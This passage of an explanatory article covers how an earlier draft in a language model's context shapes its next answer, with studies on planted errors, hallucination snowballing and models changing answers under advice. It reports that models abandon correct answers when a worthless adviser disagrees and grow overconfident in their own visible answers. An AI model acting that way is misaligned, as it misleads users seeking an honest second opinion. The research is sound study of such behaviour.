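# How an earlier answer in the context changes what a language model answers next

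## How a model writes an answer, and what it sees when asked again

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write an answer one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. The context is all the text a model receives before it writes, including instructions, the question, earlier messages and any earlier answer. People often ask a model to check an answer or try again. If the earlier answer is still in the context, the model may write something different from what it would have written from the question alone. A draft is an existing answer that someone may place in the context.

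### Tokens and probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, a rare word is usually several, and digits and punctuation marks have their own tokens. The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate step picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the token picked is one that marks the end of the answer.

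Write $x$ for the context and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model is asked, "A jacket costs 80 euros after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The right answer is 100, since 80 is 80% of 100. A common mistake is to add 20% of 80 to 80, which gives 96. The instructions ask for the name of the operation and then the number, so an answer is three tokens long: "Divide", a colon, and "100". The probabilities that follow are invented.

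The first token is "Divide" with probability 0.60 or "Add" with probability 0.40. After "Divide", the probability of a colon is 0.98, and after "Divide:", the probability of 100 is 0.95. The full answer "Divide: 100" therefore has a probability of 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.56. The probability of "Add: 96" is 0.40 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.35. An answer that starts with "Add" can still end in 100, but if the probability of 100 after "Add:" is only 0.04, the probability of "Add: 100" is below 0.02.

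So the chance of writing 100 as the third token is 0.95 in one case and 0.04 in the other. The model and the question are the same in both cases, and the only difference is one word the model wrote earlier.

The model calculates the next word in the same way whoever wrote the earlier ones. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 three options for the Latin word for "ant", writes the start of the model's reply ("The answer is ("), and allows one more token. The model adds "C". Claude models from 4.6 on reject partly written replies like this, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, though they still accept complete earlier replies that someone else wrote.

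### Sampling and temperature

Tokens are usually picked by sampling, which means drawing them at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the jacket example, about 40 runs in 100 would open with "Add", and most of those would end in 96. Overall, about 57% of runs would end in 100 and about 35% in 96, so two runs of the same question would end in different numbers slightly more than half the time.

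Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. With temperature $T$, each probability $p_i$ becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the probabilities of "Divide" and "Add" change from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.69 and 0.31, and at 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. At temperature zero the program takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, so every run should open with "Divide".

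Many users can no longer set the temperature. Anthropic's API, the channel through which software calls its models, rejects any non-default temperature on the newest ones. From API version 2026-10-21, a request that sets the temperature at all fails on every Claude model. OpenAI's reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before the final answer, generally accept no sampling settings, according to a table that a user compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's developer forum. That table reflects one user's testing of older models, and OpenAI's current ones may behave differently. Still, anyone who asks a current model the same question twice should expect two separate draws.

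### A conversation is earlier text, sent again

A model keeps no memory between requests, so each new request in a conversation contains everything so far. In an example from Anthropic's API guide, a first request with the greeting "Hello, Claude" has 12 input tokens, and a follow-up with the greeting, the reply and a new question has 30. OpenAI likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless".

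Both companies can also store a conversation on their servers, so that the developer sends only the new message. The model still has to receive the old text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in the conversation as input again.

Each message in the request has a message role, a label that marks who the text comes from. The system role carries instructions, the user role carries the person's messages, the assistant role carries the model's own earlier replies, and the tool role carries results from programs the model has called. Details vary, and in Anthropic's API tool results travel inside user messages. The sender attaches the label, so it doesn't prove where the text came from. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages may be synthetic. An experimenter can therefore insert an error under the assistant role, or paste the model's own draft into a user message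 as though a stranger had written it. Only experiments can settle whether the label changes the model's verdict.

### Four ways of asking a second time

Suppose the model's draft on the jacket question reads "20% of 80 is 16, and adding it back gives 96 euros." Someone who wants a second opinion can ask for a new answer or a review. A review judges whether the draft is correct. Either request can be made in more than one way.

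| Procedure | What the model receives | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh solve | The jacket question, with no trace of the draft | An answer |
| Visible-draft solve | The jacket question, the draft ending in 96, and a request to answer the question again | An answer |
| Same-session review | The conversation that produced the draft, with the question under the user role and the draft under the assistant role, then a request to judge the draft | A verdict |
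| Fresh review | A new conversation, whose single user message holds the question, the draft as quoted material, and a request to judge it | A verdict |

A fresh solve samples from $p(y \mid x)$, while a visible-draft solve samples from $p(y \mid x, d, r)$, where $d$ is the draft and $r$ is the new request. In the visible-draft solve, every factor in the product depends on the draft, starting with the first token. The formula doesn't determine how large the effect is or whether it improves the answer.

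For a question this short, the two kinds of review contain nearly the same words. They differ in the label on the draft and in any hidden reasoning that comes with it. After an hour's conversation, they would differ much more, because the same-session review would also contain abandoned attempts, the user's objections, and perhaps hints about which answer the user hoped for.

Getting a model to solve a problem afresh within a running conversation takes some care. On Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic checks whether a developer has altered earlier messages while keeping reasoning that came after them. If so, the API rejects the request or, if the developer chooses, drops the affected reasoning. For conversations that have grown too long, Anthropic recommends replacing the history with a summary in one new message, after which the model "thinks afresh". But if the summary states that the jacket cost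 96 euros, it puts a shorter version of the draft back in the context, without the working that might have exposed the mistake.

### Whether earlier reasoning comes along

A reasoning model also writes its reasoning as tokens, often thousands of them, and the final answer depends on them just as "100" depends on "Divide". Providers differ in what they do with this text when the conversation continues, and their defaults have changed.

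For models released before GPT-5.6, OpenAI by default leaves reasoning from earlier turns out of the next context. For the GPT-5.6 models, it keeps that reasoning by default, and developers can choose either behaviour with the `reasoning.context` setting. Reasoning does not pass from one model family to another. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in context by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, on Sonnet from 4.6, on Haiku 5.5, and on its Fable and Mythos models; older models keep only reasoning from the current turn. For gpt-oss, which anyone can run because its weights are public, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer.

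With default settings, a model reviewing its draft in the same session sees only the draft's final text on GPT-5.5, but also sees the reasoning behind it on GPT-5.6. A result from one may therefore not hold for the other, even with identical prompts. A fresh review on OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial models cannot include the raw reasoning, because neither API returns it in readable form. Anthropic says that keeping earlier reasoning does not harm performance, but it gives no figures, and its claim is about performance in general rather than a model's ability to find mistakes in its own working.

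### What a new chat can carry over

A new chat leaves out the old conversation's text, but some of its content may carry over. OpenAI explains that when a user has switched on ChatGPT's reference to chat history, relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". This kind of memory is extra text in the context that the service selects and the user did not type.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library, and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT may show the sources it used under a reply, but the list can be incomplete, so a source that isn't listed may still have influenced the reply. Deleting an old chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. ChatGPT can use existing memories even in a temporary chat, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting it.

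Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and saves material during a chat, so the next conversation can contain it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The user can turn memory off for a single chat, but only before the first message, and Claude then neither uses memory nor searches past chats. This suits solving a problem afresh better than an incognito chat, which Anthropic describes mainly in terms of what is saved afterward. Google also turned on Gemini's use of past chats by default when it introduced the feature, according to *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

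Projects are the most likely way for an earlier draft to get into a new chat's context. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that a project keeps chats, files and instructions together as shared context. With project-only memory, a chat can draw on other conversations in the project but not on those outside it. If the draft is in a project file or another chat in the project, the model may not be solving the problem from scratch when the user opens a new chat there.

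OpenAI notes that memory does not retain every detail, so it probably would not keep the price of a jacket, but it might keep the conclusion of a week's analysis. An API call with no stored conversation attached avoids nearly all of these ways for an earlier answer to reach the model. Even then, the provider adds a little text of its own. Anthropic, for example, writes the reasoning settings into the prompt.

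### Other reasons two answers differ

Sampling is the most obvious reason a second answer differs from the first, but setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition in the chips' routines depends on the batch's shape. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt at temperature zero can therefore produce different tokens depending on whether it is processed alone or with other requests.

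The rounding differences usually affect only the last digits and don't change the output. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can reverse the order, so the model writes a different word and the rest of the text can diverge from there, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. Rounding would not reverse the order of the two tokens in the jacket example, at 0.60 and 0.40, but it could if they were at 0.5001 and 0.4999.

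In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributed differences between repeated runs to changes in the batch of requests processed together. They disputed engineers' long-standing explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises their account, in which the model's computing routines are often perfectly repeatable for a given batch. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". Routines whose results do not depend on the batch can remedy this, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them.

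How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with the random seed fixed, and found that divergences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, but the figure comes from the marketing blog of a company that sells a code-editing model. The two findings are compatible, because one rare token change near the start of a long answer makes the whole output count as different.

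*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also shifts the probabilities when the temperature is above zero, though in a case like the jacket question the random draw would have a much larger effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that responses vary with batch size, chip type and number of chips. It recommends that evaluators with enough resources sample randomly over several runs instead of relying on a single run at temperature zero.

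The model itself may also have changed. A model name in an API can redirect to another model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that `gpt-5.6` sends requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Models can also be withdrawn, and OpenAI set a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for `gpt-5.2-chat-latest`. Anyone repeating a question months later should check which model answered. Even a published model with fixed weights can perform differently between hosting companies because they format the messages differently or store the numbers at lower precision.

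Wording is harder to hold constant. "What did it cost before?" and "Are you sure about that price?" give the model different contexts, and a visible-draft solve always needs extra words to introduce the draft and ask for a new answer. If a fresh solve gives 100 and a visible-draft solve gives 96, the difference could come from the draft, the extra words, or random sampling, and a single pair of runs isn't enough to determine which. Isolating the draft's effect takes many runs of each procedure on the same model version and settings, with the wording matched as closely as the draft allows.

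## Why an answer already in the context changes the next one

Suppose a model answers a question $x$ with $y_1$, then answers it again with $y_2$. In a fresh solve, the model doesn't see $y_1$, so it draws $y_2$ from $p(y_2 \mid x)$, the same distribution that produced $y_1$. In a visible-draft solve, $y_1$ is in the context, so the model draws $y_2$ from $p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$, which depends on what the first answer was. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm from a bad context as the gap in performance between these two cases.

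### What a match between two answers is worth

How much a second answer confirms a matching first answer depends on whether the first was in the context when the model generated the second, though people tend to treat any match as confirmation.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one 60% of the time on every question. If it answers a question twice without seeing its first answer, both answers are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The two answers agree 52% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69% of the time.

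Now suppose the first answer is in the context, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when that answer is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong. These figures are invented, like those in the table.

| First answer | Second answer | Two fresh solves | Second solve sees the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36% | 54% |
| Right | Wrong | 24% | 6% |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | 6% |
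| Wrong | Wrong | 16% | 34% |

The second answer is right 60% of the time in both columns, so the visible draft has not changed accuracy. Agreement has risen from 52% to 88%, but an agreed answer is now right only 61% of the time (54 out of 88), barely above the 60% the model started with.

A second answer that matches the first is useful evidence that the first is right only if right answers get matched more often than wrong ones. When the model solves the problem again without seeing its first answer, it matches a right first answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. When it can see the first answer, the rates are 90% and 85%, a ratio of 1.06. Someone who saw only the overall agreement rate of 88% might conclude that the model had become much more reliable.

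The example assumes the same 60% chance on every question. A model that always got the same 60% of the questions right and the rest wrong would agree with itself every time, even without seeing its earlier answers, and the agreement would mean nothing. Real models fall between the two cases.

### Copying earlier text

Copying is the best understood way that earlier text shapes later text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that contain many small components called attention heads. At each token, a head attends to earlier tokens and carries forward information from those it attends to most. When a token appears for the second time, some heads, called induction heads, attend to whatever followed it the first time, which makes the same continuation more likely. If a draft in the context contains "gives 96 euros" and the new answer has just reached "gives", an induction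 head would attend to "96".

Researchers find these heads by feeding a model a list of tokens twice over. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses $N = 1000$ common tokens and gives each head the score

$$\frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to token $j$ when the model is at token $i$. The token at position $N+1$, for example, also occurred at position 1, so position 2 holds the token that came next the first time. A head that always attended there would score 1.

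*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured prefix-matching scores in eight small open models. The top head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. The paper then compared the effect of switching off each model's top head with that of switching off random heads. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, switching off the top head lowered a score for completing copied sequences by 1.41, while switching off the other main component in the same layer, which does not look back at earlier tokens, lowered it by 2.16. So induction heads do contribute to copying, but they work with other parts of the network. Models with higher induction scores tended to benefit more from context, but with only eight models the correlation could easily have been chance.

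Larger models behave similarly. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed the top 1% and 3% of induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B, which then got worse at recognising sequences that followed a pattern. Results on sequences without a pattern were mixed, and were in the opposite direction in a Qwen model. Removing both the induction heads and the neurons that respond to repetition reduced recognition of patterned sequences the most.

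This evidence is causal because the experimenters changed the suspected part and the behaviour changed. But they used artificial sequences, so applying the result to a model that repeats its own wrong answer to a word problem is an inference. A model can also repeat the 96 in different words, which a head that matches tokens would explain less well.

### Repetition that reinforces itself

When a model repeats an earlier answer, it adds another copy to the context. If each copy makes the next more likely, the model should do worse after several failed attempts than after one.

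Nam and colleagues tested this by writing the same wrong answer into the history several times as the assistant's earlier replies, with the user only repeating the question each time. Averaged over six question sets, three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their performance after one planted error, depending on the model, and 24% to 62% after five.

The strongest evidence comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The planted error was a wrong option chosen at random, so if a model ignored it and spread its own mistakes evenly, that option would account for about a third of them. Across seven models, it accounted for 45% to 87% of wrong choices after two repetitions of the error and 75% to 99% after ten. The random choice matters because in the coding test with wrong solutions, and on any mathematics problem that the model sometimes got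 wrong, the planted error was the model's own most common mistake, which it might well have made again anyway.

The answers also became less varied. Nam and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 50 questions and computed their entropy, which is 0 if a model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks all four equally often. For Gemma 2 9B, entropy fell from 0.86 with no earlier answer to 0.46 after two repetitions, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten. Repeating a correct answer also reduced variety. When the history contained the same working program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that program all 50 times on three of five coding problems. Without the program in the history, it wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those three problems. This count treats any difference in the text as a new program, so it measures variety in wording more than in method.

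Planting five wrong solutions in the context lowered the larger commercial models' success on coding problems by 36% on average. But each model was tested only on problems it had failed on its first attempt, so this figure does not measure how much a wrong draft harms a model on problems it usually solves. The drop was 37% on 43 spatial reasoning problems, which were not selected this way. A model's initial performance on a question poorly predicted how well it resisted the wrong answer.

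*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of errors in the earlier turns of a long task and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. Because the experiment set the error rate, the errors in the history must have caused the decline, whatever the mechanism inside the model. Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned in writing before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

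Reasoning models can often recover from wrong answers in earlier turns, but they seem to have more trouble when the error is in the reasoning they are continuing. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted unhelpful passages into the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The large models were nearly perfect at spotting irrelevant passages when asked to judge them, but struggled to recover when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning. When the irrelevant passages were short, the larger models recovered less well than the smaller ones.

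Earlier text can also do harm even when it contains no wrong answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had models continue the same partial reasoning with and without a long extra input in the context. With the extra input, the models checked their work less often and stopped sooner. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" helped in both conditions, but more without the extra input. A long draft may therefore change the next answer partly because of its length.

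### Consistent documents and early commitment

Copying does not explain why a model would invent new support for an earlier mistake. An older line of work attributes this behavior to training. Models learn to predict text from documents, and documents mostly stay consistent. An article that gives a price as 96 euros in its first paragraph rarely gives it as 100 in its fifth. A model that has learned this pattern well will assign low probability to a reply that contradicts what it has already written.

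In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that this explained a failure they found in GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Their 1,500 yes/no questions, in three sets, asked whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and gave an explanation afterwards. Accuracy averaged 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 was not prime, then gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685.

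The researchers extracted the false supporting claims and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In the new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the limited amount of computation a transformer can do before it writes a token. Some problems need a chain of calculations, each depending on the last, so a model that has to answer in its first token must sometimes guess. The guess then stays in the context, and the explanation has to fit it, an effect they called snowballing. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 did not help much, which makes sense if the problem is that the answer comes before the working.

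The models could often recognise the errors in new sessions, but this result does not isolate what caused them. "Is 9,677 divisible by 13?" is an easier question than "Is 9,677 prime?", so a model might do better on it even with no earlier answer in the context. Every question in a set also had the same right answer, "Yes" for the primes and "No" for the other two sets, so a general bias towards one word could have raised or lowered the error rate. A cleaner test would force the first word to be "Yes" in half the runs and "No" in the other half, then compare the explanations.

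The same pattern may appear in longer answers about facts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, checked successive claims in answers from Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims (the rate after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29%), but those claims clustered more strongly.

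Runs of errors can mean only that a model has reached a topic it knows little about. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti kept only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but a single answer can still move from a familiar part of a topic to an obscure one. Chakrabarti also tested an intervention at points where the model's probabilities diverged strongly from those of a stronger model. It narrowed the spread of the disagreement over possible next tokens while keeping the average the same. Applied only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This supports the idea that what happens right after an error matters, but the procedure uses a stronger model during generation, so it may also have steered the text towards true statements.

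*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes learned associations as a cause, an explanation between copying and consistency. During training, a model learns which phrases tend to appear together, so a phrase in the context makes the phrases that usually accompany it more likely. Repeating a wrong answer in the context would strengthen its association with the question, much as mentioning "The Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

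None of this work varied how consistent the training documents were, so the explanation from pretraining remains a hypothesis. There is causal evidence that later training can change the behaviour. Nam and colleagues trained small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, using either ordinary prompts or prompts containing planted mistakes. On science exam questions with three planted wrong answers in the history, Gemma 2 2B scored 55% before this training, 71% after training on ordinary prompts and 88% after training on prompts with mistakes. The improvement did not reliably carry over to conversations in which the model had to recover from its own successive errors. In those conversations, the model may be unable to solve the problem, as well as being misled by what it wrote earlier.

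### Hiding the first answer

Most of the experiments so far put wrong answers in the context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) instead used the model's own answer, right or wrong, and compared trials that showed it with trials that hid it. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

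In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city and replied with a single letter. In the second turn, it received the conversation again, with its answer either shown or replaced by "xx", along with advice attributed to a fictional language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The model then gave a final answer. It went through 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions, at temperature 1. The prompts for shown and hidden answers were nearly identical, so the extra words that introduce a draft could not explain much of the difference between their results.

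The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% when hidden and 39.2% when shown. When the first answer was shown and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. In the hidden trials, the model was largely just sampling again, so a change may be only the ordinary variation between two samples.

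Kumaran and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, using the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. Showing the model its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, its confidence was almost exactly what it should have been.

The model may have just copied the letter of its earlier answer. To test this, the researchers switched to a task it could do perfectly, choosing which of two numbers was even, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed that wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so its responses still depended on the question. This is weaker evidence about the original task, because a model is most likely to override a tendency to copy when the question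 is easy for it. Copying might play a larger part when the question is about a city the model has learned little about.

Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in the context than to facts learned in training. To test this, the researchers made up 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The effect remained, but it disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size.

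| Experiment | Changed when hidden | Changed when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, invented cities described in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, first answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| o1-preview, real cities | 42.6% | 18.1% |

Copying alone doesn't easily explain the third row, because the letter was still there to copy. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because it is its own, and compare this with people's tendency to defend choices they have made. The comparison may be fair, but the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, and that alone could have made the model more likely to disregard the other model's answer.

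The same model that held on to its visible answers gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The model should keep its answer in this example. But in trials that hid the model's earlier answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would. A shift of that size here would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. When the earlier answer was shown, opposing advice had twice the effect it should have had, even after correcting for the boost from seeing that answer.

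The clearest case is an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose advice on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect. Yet with its first answer hidden, the model followed such opposing advice more than half the time when its confidence was below 0.77.

Both tendencies also appeared in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. With blank advice, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was shown. With opposing advice, it changed more than 80% of its answers in both conditions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also tended to keep visible answers, though the researchers could not measure its confidence and tested it on only 150 questions per condition. A small DeepSeek model could not follow the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it. Kumaran and colleagues published a version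 of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 that reported the same two main findings.

These results suggest two opposite mistakes people can make when asking a model for a second opinion. A model that is shown its earlier answer and asked for a final one may repeat that answer with more confidence. It may also change its answer when told that someone disagrees, even if the objection is worthless. It is uncertain how far this applies to long answers, since the models in the main experiment had only a one-letter answer to look at and no working to check.

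### Whether a draft can add information

There is a simple argument that looking at a draft should never help. The model computed the draft from the question, so anything the draft reveals about the right answer was already available from the question. Write $t$ for the right answer. For an ideal reasoner who knows everything the model learned in training,

$$p(t \mid x, y_1) = p(t \mid x)$$

Sampling adds randomness to the draft, but the random numbers are unrelated to the correct answer. The draft therefore adds no information about that answer beyond what the question already provides, so reading it should not change the reasoner's confidence.

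The argument holds only if the draft came from the same model with no outside help. A draft written by another model, or with the help of a search engine or code execution, may contain facts the second attempt would not otherwise have. The argument also assumes unlimited computation, but a language model, unlike an ideal reasoner, has not already worked out everything that follows from the question.

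For example, whether 8,051 is prime depends only on the number itself, so a draft that reads "no, 8,051 = 83 × 97" adds nothing in the ideal case. But someone working by hand would have to try 22 smaller primes before reaching 83. With the draft, they can skip that search and check the answer with one multiplication.

Models benefit from stored work in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the models answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. The steps came from the same model and the same question, so they would give an ideal reasoner no new information, but they let the model spread the work over many tokens. Mistakes in stored work also carry over into what follows. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its response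 contained false claims that it could recognise as false in a separate session.

Whether a visible draft helps on balance depends on how well the model separates good drafts from bad ones. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are right, $r$ the repair rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that become right, and $d$ the damage rate, which is the share of right drafts that become wrong. Accuracy after the second attempt is

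$$p(1-d) + (1-p)\,r$$

Revision raises accuracy above $p$ only if the ratio of the repair rate to the damage rate, $r/d$, is greater than $p/(1-p)$. In the example with 60% accuracy, the repair rate was 15% and the damage rate 10%. Their ratio, 1.5, equals 0.6/0.4, so accuracy stayed the same. A model that is right 90% of the time needs a ratio above 9 to improve. If it spoils 2% of its right drafts, it has to repair more than 18% of its wrong ones.

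The kind of draft also matters. A factorisation is far faster to check than to find, but the single letter in the latitude experiment gave the model no work to reuse and nothing to check. The argument for the ideal reasoner therefore applies almost unchanged in that experiment, and the model's confidence should not have changed. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer, so its accuracy could not have improved, but its confidence still rose.

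## Solving again from the question alone, or with the earlier answer in view

Someone who wants a second answer has to decide whether to show the model the draft. Most real drafts include working, unlike the single letter in the latitude experiment, and many current models reason at length before they answer. Such a model might find a mistake in the draft and then either discard the draft or still follow the reasoning that led to the mistake.

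### What one wrong draft costs

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how models solved problems from the question alone and with an earlier draft in view. Every draft was wrong. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about code, and the number puzzle Game of 24. They prompted the model to go through the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, record a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then write a full solution. The model could reuse sound ideas from the draft.

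The researchers ran eight open models on every problem and picked the three best on each task. They kept only the problems on which those three had produced at least two right and at least two wrong answers. This left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 (an American mathematics competition), 132 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond, and 653 of the 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles. The wrong answers, without the hidden reasoning, served as drafts. Each model then answered every remaining problem 16 times with no draft, 16 with one wrong draft and 16 with two.

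The drafts therefore contain mistakes that capable models actually make. But the selection excludes problems those models nearly always solve, so the experiment can't measure how a wrong draft affects answers to easy questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 (10 problems) | HMMT 2025 (21 problems) | Game of 24 (653 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% → 88.1% | 91.1% → 84.8% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% → 98.8% | 99.4% → 99.4% | not run |
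| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% → 43.8% | 61.0% → 48.5% | 77.3% → 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% → 17.5% | 58.6% → 20.5% | 78.3% → 41.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% → 67.5% | 80.4% → 65.5% | 79.5% → 56.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 41.3% | 49.7% → 36.9% | 78.5% → 43.4% |

Each cell shows accuracy with no draft, then with one wrong draft. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and the Nemotron models come from Nvidia.

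On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B went from 83 correct answers out of 160 to 28, while GPT-5 went from 142 to 141. This set has only ten problems, each worth 10 points of the score, so it is weak evidence about mathematics in general, and the larger sets are better. On Game of 24, all eight open models lost at least 20 points. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 47.0% to 16.9%, below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options. Distraction alone would be unlikely to push the score below chance, so the wrong drafts probably steered the model towards particular wrong options.

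On HMMT 2024, however, Qwen3-8B and a small Llama model did slightly better with wrong drafts than without, though their scores without drafts were low, at 21.9% and 5.1%.

The commercial models lost much less. One wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about 4. Because of the expense, Cheng and colleagues tested these models only on the mathematics sets, using problems chosen to be moderately hard for open models. Gemini 3 Pro got 91% to 99% of those right with no draft, so it may resist wrong drafts well, or it may find these problems easy enough to redo. Testing it on problems it only sometimes solves would separate the two explanations. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

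In the latitude experiment, the model stopped favouring a visible answer when the prompt credited it to another model. Here, other models wrote every draft GPT-OSS-20B saw, and it still lost more than almost any other model, though the prompt didn't name an author. At the least, a wrong draft can do harm even when the model has given no earlier answer of its own.

### How closely the new answer follows the draft

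A lower score could mean that the model borrowed from the draft or that the draft confused it. To find out which, Cheng and colleagues used Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree-edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one point.

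With the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a draft might be 2 × 6 + 8 − 4, which makes 16. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives 2 × 6 + 8 + 4 = 24, a distance of 1 from the draft. Another solution, 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2) = 24, needs several changes because its expression tree has a different shape.

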